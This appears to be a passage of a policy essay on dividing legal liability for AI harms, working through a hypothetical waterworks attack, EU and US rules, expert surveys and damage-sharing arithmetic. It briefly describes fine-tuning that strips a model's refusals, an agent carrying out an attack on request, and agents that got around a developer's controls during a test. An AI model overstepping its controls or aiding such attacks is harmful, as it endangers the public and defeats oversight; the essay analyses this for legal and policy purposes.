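The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. This exempts the volunteers who maintain llama.cpp and a researcher who posts a model and earns nothing from it. If a manufacturer puts that software into a product it sells, the victim can claim against the manufacturer but not the developer. Liability then falls on the party that makes money from the product and could have checked the software it used.

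The position of a company that gives away a model to attract customers is less certain. Moonshot and Zhipu do not charge for downloads, but open releases are part of how they do business, so it would be strange to treat them as volunteers. But the Directive's examples of commercial supply are mainly cases where users pay money or hand over personal data, and someone who downloads weights may do neither. Courts will have to settle whether such releases count as commercial supply.

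The Directive also covers makers of components, such as a commercial model built into someone else's product. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, its maker and the product's manufacturer are both liable, and the victim may recover the full amount from either. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market becomes its manufacturer. A company cannot pay a victim less because a third party, such as a hacker, helped cause the damage, but it may try to recover money from that third party afterwards.

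### One altered model under three sets of rules

This version of the waterworks story has no hosting company. Aldine spent $200 million training its model, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and Bexley spent $50,000 on the fine-tuning that removed the refusals. Bexley sold the result as an agent, which carried out the attack itself when Drew told it to. As before, two hospital patients died.

Under SB 1047, only Aldine would have had duties. Bexley's $50,000 is far below the $10 million that would have made it a developer. Aldine could have faced a penalty even though two deaths are not mass casualties, because the bill forbade a release that created an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, and a violation that caused even one death could bring a penalty. The attorney general would have argued that a company creates such a risk by publishing a model it knows can attack waterworks. The penalty could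 have reached $20 million for a first violation. It would have gone into a state fund, so the families would probably have had to sue for negligence.

The drafting mistake would not have helped Aldine much either. The bill regulated Aldine's publication of the weights, and those weights were on the bill's list even if Bexley's altered version was not.

The Hawley–Murphy bill would apply most easily to Drew, as an operator, though existing law already makes deliberate hacking a crime. Bexley would be the next easiest to hold liable. It developed an agent, could have read Aldine's published warning, and removed the safeguards without noticing, so it would struggle to show that its safeguards were reasonable. Aldine's liability would depend on whether publishing a model counts as developing an agent and whether refusals that anyone can remove count as reasonable safeguards. The bill leaves both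 questions open. Aldine knew more about the danger than anyone else, so it would be strange if the bill exempted it because it had only published a model.

If the town were in Belgium and the events happened in 2027, the open-source exemption would not apply to Aldine, because its model was trained with well over 10^25 operations. Regulators could fine Aldine if it had failed to assess and reduce the risk before release. Bexley used far less than a third of Aldine's computing power, so it would have no duties as the provider of a model. But Bexley sold a product, so the families could claim compensation from it without proving that it was careless. Bexley could reply that a programming agent is not defective merely because a criminal misused it, but this defence would be weak unless the agent had resisted Drew. People can fairly expect a commercial agent not to attack a waterworks on request,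 and the model that Bexley started from would have refused.

The families could also claim against Aldine, but only if its release was commercial and the model was already defective when released. Aldine would say that the model refused such requests when it was published and that Bexley's fine-tuning removed the refusals. The families could reply that a model that loses its refusals by accident during ordinary fine-tuning was never safe enough to build on.

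| Party | SB 1047 | Hawley–Murphy bill | European rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldine | The only company with duties; a penalty of up to $20 million | Unclear | Safety duties and fines; compensation only if the release was commercial and the model defective |
| Bexley | No duties | Probably liable as a developer | Probably owes compensation as manufacturer |
| Drew | Outside the bill | Liable as an operator | Answers under ordinary criminal and civil law |
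| Volunteers who wrote the software library | No duties | Unlikely to be liable | Exempt if their work is non-commercial |

SB 1047 put all the duties on the party that had the knowledge, and gave Bexley no reason to spend an afternoon rerunning the refusal tests. The Directive gives Bexley a strong reason to run them, because Bexley will have to pay if the product is defective. The Directive does less about an altered model that someone posts for free, since there may be no manufacturer to sue. Europe then relies on what the AI Act requires Aldine to do before it publishes the weights.

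## Methods for dividing responsibility among several parties

Under the European rules, the families in the waterworks story might recover all their losses from Bexley, which altered and sold the model, or from Aldine, which trained it. The rules give much less guidance on how those companies should share the cost. There are several methods for dividing responsibility, but the result can depend more on whether the parties most at fault have any money than on which method is used.

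### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 AI experts completed the study in three rounds. They rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing each of 24 risks, including fraud, cyberattacks and misaligned systems, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

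Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, and users received at most a moderate rating. Companies that supply computing power and data also scored fairly low. One participant reasoned that developers decide a model's design and default settings, which directly affect its output.

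The experts agreed less closely than the medians suggest. The study counted answers as a consensus when 90 per cent of the experts were within one point of the median, so a consensus on 4 can include experts who answered 3 or 5. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

The study's main limitation is that the experts rated responsibility for addressing a risk, defined as a mixture of an actor's obligation to take the lead, its ability to help and its part in causing the harm. A government can therefore score 5 without having trained a model. The ratings are still reasonable evidence that specialists expect developers to prevent harm, and they support a duty on developers to test their models.

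A court can't use responsibility ratings to decide how much of a loss Aldine should pay. If a judge converted the ratings into shares, giving 5 points each to Aldine and the government, 3 to the saboteur Drew and 2 to the hosting company Corran, the government would owe a third of the damage and Drew only a fifth. The ratings rank actors but don't measure how much responsibility each one bears, and a rating for users in general is a poor guide to the responsibility of a user who sets out to cut off a town's water. A low rating for infrastructure companies also doesn't excuse Corran, the only party that could have stopped Drew during the attack.

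The experts also rated users and the public as the most vulnerable to these risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that the companies best able to prevent harm therefore don't suffer most of it, and that a developer that slows down to be careful falls behind its rivals. This is a good reason to make developers bear more of the cost, but it doesn't determine how much.

### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that somebody makes a deliberate choice at every stage of building an AI system, so a court can trace a harmful output back through those choices even if nobody intended it.

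| Layer | The choice | In the waterworks story |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What to train the system to do well | Aldine wants a model that programs well |
| Training | Which data, rewards and corrections to use | Aldine trains the model to refuse attacks |
| Deployment | Who gets the system, for what purpose and with what safeguards | Bexley sells it and Corran hosts it |
| Use | What to ask for | Drew asks for help with an attack |
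| Continuing care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Corran does not watch for attack code |

Responsibility at each layer depends on how specific a party's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert compares this to making dice. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way has chosen the result of every throw, while someone who makes a fair die has chosen only the odds. A language model is like a die with very many sides. Aldine did not choose the words that helped Drew, but it chose the training that affected how likely such words were. It is therefore less responsible for the particular answer than if it had written it, but it is still responsible for that likelihood.

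A court would then ask whether it can attribute a choice to a party, whether that choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the loss the party should bear. Drew acted with purpose, Aldine knew what its model could do, and Bexley was careless about the refusals. This ranks the parties by what they knew and wanted, but Hilbert leaves the percentages to the ordinary rules for comparing fault, so two juries could divide the same loss quite differently.

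*Operational Agency* offers a graph for tracing how people and AI systems influenced one another. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that reproduce protected material on a large scale. The graph would record each agent's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence about the people behind it. This could show a jury that the user made an innocent request and that someone else had omitted a safeguard. The jury would still have to decide how much weight to give each link in the graph.

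Hilbert would reduce the developer's liability and increase the deployer's or user's if someone downstream strips the safeguards from a model. He is discussing models accessed through a developer's servers, where removing a safeguard usually means defeating a precaution that the developer still maintains. He also suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility for an open model from its developer to its deployers and users.

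The suggestion about warnings is hard to accept when the victims are strangers. A warning lets Bexley decide whether to take a risk, but the hospital patients never made that decision. Hilbert's own emphasis on foreseeability should also limit how much liability shifts, and he accepts that a company stays liable if its safeguards were inadequate. Removing safeguards should therefore shift much less responsibility when it is routine than when nobody could have expected it. If a criminal used an unmodified copy of Kimi K3, no responsibility would shift away from Moonshot on this ground.

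### When nobody can prove the shares

A victim may be able to show that several companies together caused an injury, but not how much each contributed. One company might have supplied the data, another trained the model, a third altered it and a fourth sold it. Hilbert notes that joint and several liability already applies when courts cannot separate the contributions. For AI, he suggests borrowing from three other schemes.

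The American Superfund law makes companies that contributed to pollution pay for cleaning it up. As Hilbert describes it, each company is liable for its share and must produce evidence if it thinks it should pay less. A similar rule for AI would reward companies for keeping good records, because a laboratory with complete logs could show that its part was small.

Common funds spread the cost of harm from vaccines and nuclear power. A tax on each vaccine dose pays for injuries, and claimants benefit from presumptions about what caused their injuries. About 60 per cent of awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. All nuclear operators must contribute to a shared insurance pool.

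A fund would suit many similar injuries with uncertain causes, such as delusions among heavy users of chatbots. It is less useful after a hacking attack that left detailed logs. A fund also weakens the incentive to be careful if a reckless laboratory pays the same levy as a cautious one. Hilbert therefore treats funds as an addition to liability based on fault.

### A $100 million loss

Suppose the waterworks attack caused $100 million in damage, a court has decided each party's share of the fault, and Drew and Bexley have no money.

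| Party | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew, the user | 60% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bexley, the modifier | 20% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Aldine, the laboratory | 15% | $15 million | $75 million |
| Corran, the host | 5% | $5 million | $25 million |
| Total for the victims | | $20 million | $100 million |

Under several liability, the victims lose the $80 million that Drew and Bexley should have paid. Under joint and several liability, they can collect everything from Aldine or Corran. If those two then split the loss in proportion to their fault, each pays five times its own share. Aldine bears three quarters of the loss, because its own share is $15 million of the $20 million the two originally owed.

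The choice of rule matters far more here than the exact percentages. If the jury had assigned 20 per cent of the blame to Aldine and 15 per cent to Bexley, Aldine would pay $5 million more under either rule. Switching from several liability to joint and several liability adds $60 million to what it pays.

The rule also affects whether Aldine takes precautions. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 5 per cent, and Aldine could cut it to 1 per cent by spending $3 million to make its model's refusals survive further training. The precaution would prevent an average of $4 million in damage, so it is worth taking. If Aldine skips it and is therefore negligent, it expects to pay $750,000 under several liability (5 per cent of $15 million), so a company interested only in money would skip it. Under joint and several liability, Aldine expects to pay $3.75 million (5 per cent of $75 million), so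 such a company would take the precaution.

This is a strong argument for joint and several liability where the worst offenders usually can't pay, as is likely with criminals and small modifiers. The drawback is that a party like Corran could owe the full $100 million for a small lapse. This could happen if Aldine took proper care and the attack happened anyway, because Corran would then be the only solvent party at fault. Some hosting companies might stop offering open models because of that risk.

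Many American states limit joint liability to parties above a certain share of fault, often half. That would protect Corran, but it would also protect Aldine and leave the victims with $20 million again. A better compromise, which some American courts apply, is to make a party that failed to guard against a specific crime pay the criminal's share as well as its own. The victims would then get $80 million and lose only Bexley's share. Compulsory insurance for companies that sell modified models could cover that share.

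### Early access for defenders

Some potential victims can protect themselves. A waterworks, for example, can repair its own software. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks how liability should work if defenders get a dangerous model before everyone else. In his economic model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Policymakers choose how long the bank has the AI to itself and how much liability applies if there is a breach. Liability gives the bank a reason to use that time to find and repair flaws. The theory is therefore mainly about the defender's incentives and does not cover how to divide a loss between a laboratory and a user.

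Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even though full liability makes the bank count all the harm, because the attacker reacts. In an invented example, moving from half to full liability makes the bank spend $2 million more on defence. Expected harm would fall by $3 million if the attacker did nothing different. But an attacker who knows that flaws are disappearing will hurry, so expected harm falls by only $1.5 million, which is less than the extra defence costs.

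A longer head start weakens this objection because the bank can work while the attacker has no access. With a long enough head start, full liability is best in the main version of the model. However, everyone else who would benefit from the AI must also wait. If wide access is valuable enough, a shorter head start with partial liability can be better. Depending on how much these other users lose from the delay, the best choice may be to withhold the AI, stage its release or publish it at once. When AI makes searching more productive for both sides, staged access is best in more situations, but the head start need not be longer.

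These results hold when the bank's initial exposure is small, so they may not apply to badly neglected software. They also assume that the attacker has no access to the model. If thieves have copied the weights, or a similar open model is already available, the head start is shorter than policymakers think. The results also depend on quick repairs, so they don't apply to engineered diseases.

There is some evidence that defenders use a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, to help them defend their own software and open-source programs. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that firms with access disclosed more flaws, with no detectable loss of quality or delay in repairs. This is encouraging, though a count of disclosed flaws doesn't measure how many break-ins the firms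 prevented. The program left out independent researchers who look for flaws for rewards, and it would also have left out small operators such as a town's waterworks.

Liability could also discourage laboratories from offering early access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends giving vetted defenders abilities that a developer blocks for other users. It warns that developers may hesitate to do this without explicit approval from policymakers because they fear being held liable. Courts could reduce that fear by treating careful early access as evidence of reasonable care.

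### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers, partly because of how strict liability would treat misuse. In his example, a beginner learns programming from a model that teaches it very well, then uses the skill to steal from somebody's crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay because its model helped, and he thinks almost no court would accept that. He similarly objects to holding a developer liable when a university carelessly retrains its model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university should pay unless the developer had reason to distrust it.

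Responsibility is harder to divide for general models than for narrow ones. The developer of a driving program can list most of the ways it might cause harm, and an insurer can price them. Nobody can do that for a model that people use for almost anything.

A hypothetical example illustrates his objection about benefits that the developer doesn't collect. Suppose that a release is worth $50 million to society, that the developer earns $10 million of this, and that the model will cause $20 million of harm even with reasonable care. The release would bring society a net gain of $30 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, it would owe nothing for harm that reasonable care could not prevent, so it would release the model.

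Defenders of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise useful models. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a model responds to particular requests. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine would still train its model to give too little of it, however large its grant. Only a subsidy for each useful answer would correct this, which would be hard for any government to run.

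This argument is convincing about incentives, but it means the victims would bear $20 million of losses so that everybody else could benefit. A compensation fund like those Hilbert describes could pay them without discouraging the release. Ramakrishnan sees a case for public compensation if AI causes great economic disruption, but thinks injured people should not have to go to court first to get it.

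Others would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, an approach close to what Weil defends in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can tell which abilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated code does. He thinks any sensible test would depend on how much risk a release adds and how good the reasons for the release are, which courts already consider in negligence cases. American courts have also usually reserved this kind of liability for people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them. They have usually required the activity to be uncommon too, and hacking ability may soon be common.

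The $3 million precaution also illustrates his point that strict liability can work worse than negligence when a company couldn't pay for all the harm. Suppose Aldine has only $70 million. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees it from an expected bill of 5 per cent of $70 million, or $3.5 million, which is more than the precaution costs. Under strict liability, Aldine would still owe damages in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, so the precaution saves it only 4 per cent of $70 million, or $2.8 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Negligence loses this advantage if courts can't tell that the precaution was reasonable, so it works best where somebody has set clear standards.

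Ramakrishnan thinks developers can be liable in negligence for misuse of their models, and he calls the view that they should never be liable for it "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". He leaves open how far their duty extends, and he would let judges dismiss weak claims early so that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't suppress useful models.

Like Lior, he would make some claims easier to prove. He would let a victim reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a person, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people can expect. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Product liability has a similar rule, but he points out that it would not cover harm from models that a company uses internally, from stolen weights or from many open releases, because nobody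 sold a product. His rule would help Hugging Face more than it would help someone attacked with Kimi K3, since a model that follows a criminal's instructions may be working just as its developer expected.

### The six cases compared

No method divides responsibility the same way in every case, because cases differ in what the supplier knew, what it could still control, whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether a user meant to cause it.

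| Case | What the supplier knew | Control once use began | Reversibility | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-design program | Had not considered misuse before the conference | Full over its own copy; none over similar open software | It could lock away the list but not withdraw the published idea | No |
| Chatbots with biological risk | Could not rule out serious help to weapon makers | Filters, vetting and bans, all weaker against a state | It can end access, but nobody could undo an epidemic | None proven |
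| Kimi K3 | Government tests showed it could attack small networks | None over downloaded copies | Nobody can recall the weights | None known |
| ChatGPT and Grok lawsuits | Disputed; allegedly a dangerous user in one case and a victim's complaint in another | Could refuse any request | Deaths are permanent, and images may spread | Yes, according to the plaintiffs |
| Espionage with Claude | Knew of a similar earlier case but not of these spies | Could close accounts once it noticed | Nobody can make stolen data secret again | Yes |
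| Attack on Hugging Face | Knew that agents had got around its controls | Full over the test, but it failed to notice | Repair is possible, but copied code is no longer secret | No |

The methods give the most similar results in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI made the choices at all five of Hilbert's layers, and Hilbert argues that people are more responsible for choosing a system's goal when the system behaves unexpectedly in pursuing it. OpenAI can also pay damages, so several and joint liability lead to much the same result. Gans's model adds little here because OpenAI itself was running the attackers.

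All the methods assign primary responsibility to the spies who used Claude, but they differ about Anthropic. If a court found Anthropic negligent, joint and several liability might require it to pay nearly all the damages, since victims are unlikely to collect from spies working for a foreign government. Under several liability, those victims would recover little. Hilbert would examine the decision to deploy an agent that accepted a customer's unproven claim to have permission. Ramakrishnan would also consider how a stricter check would burden honest security testers. Floridi's default would extend full responsibility to the developers of the scanning tools, which none of the other methods supports.

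In the lawsuit over Grok, Hilbert's scheme assigns a large share of responsibility to the users because their intentions were the most specific, whereas a test based on the cost of prevention would put more of it on xAI. Under several liability, where each party pays only its own share, Hilbert's division would leave Ashley St. Clair without most of her compensation if she can't find the users. Ramakrishnan's concern about lost benefits is a stronger argument for limiting OpenAI's liability than xAI's, because honest users lose more when a model refuses questions about guns than when it refuses to make images that undress real people.

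The methods disagree most about open-weight models. The Delphi ratings favour making Moonshot act before release, while Hilbert's remarks about warnings would move some of the responsibility to users. Ramakrishnan's answer depends on whether the model helps defenders enough to justify the risk, and Gans's model gives a reason to ask how much defenders could repair if they had the AI model a few months earlier. Better measurements could settle those two questions, but not who should pay when a careful and worthwhile release still injures somebody.

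For biological weapons, the rules for dividing damages could matter very little, because the compensation owed could exceed everything the responsible companies own. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough and that governments or neutral experts must check developers' precautions in advance. Most of the 272 experts seem to expect something similar, since they assigned about as much responsibility to governments as to developers.
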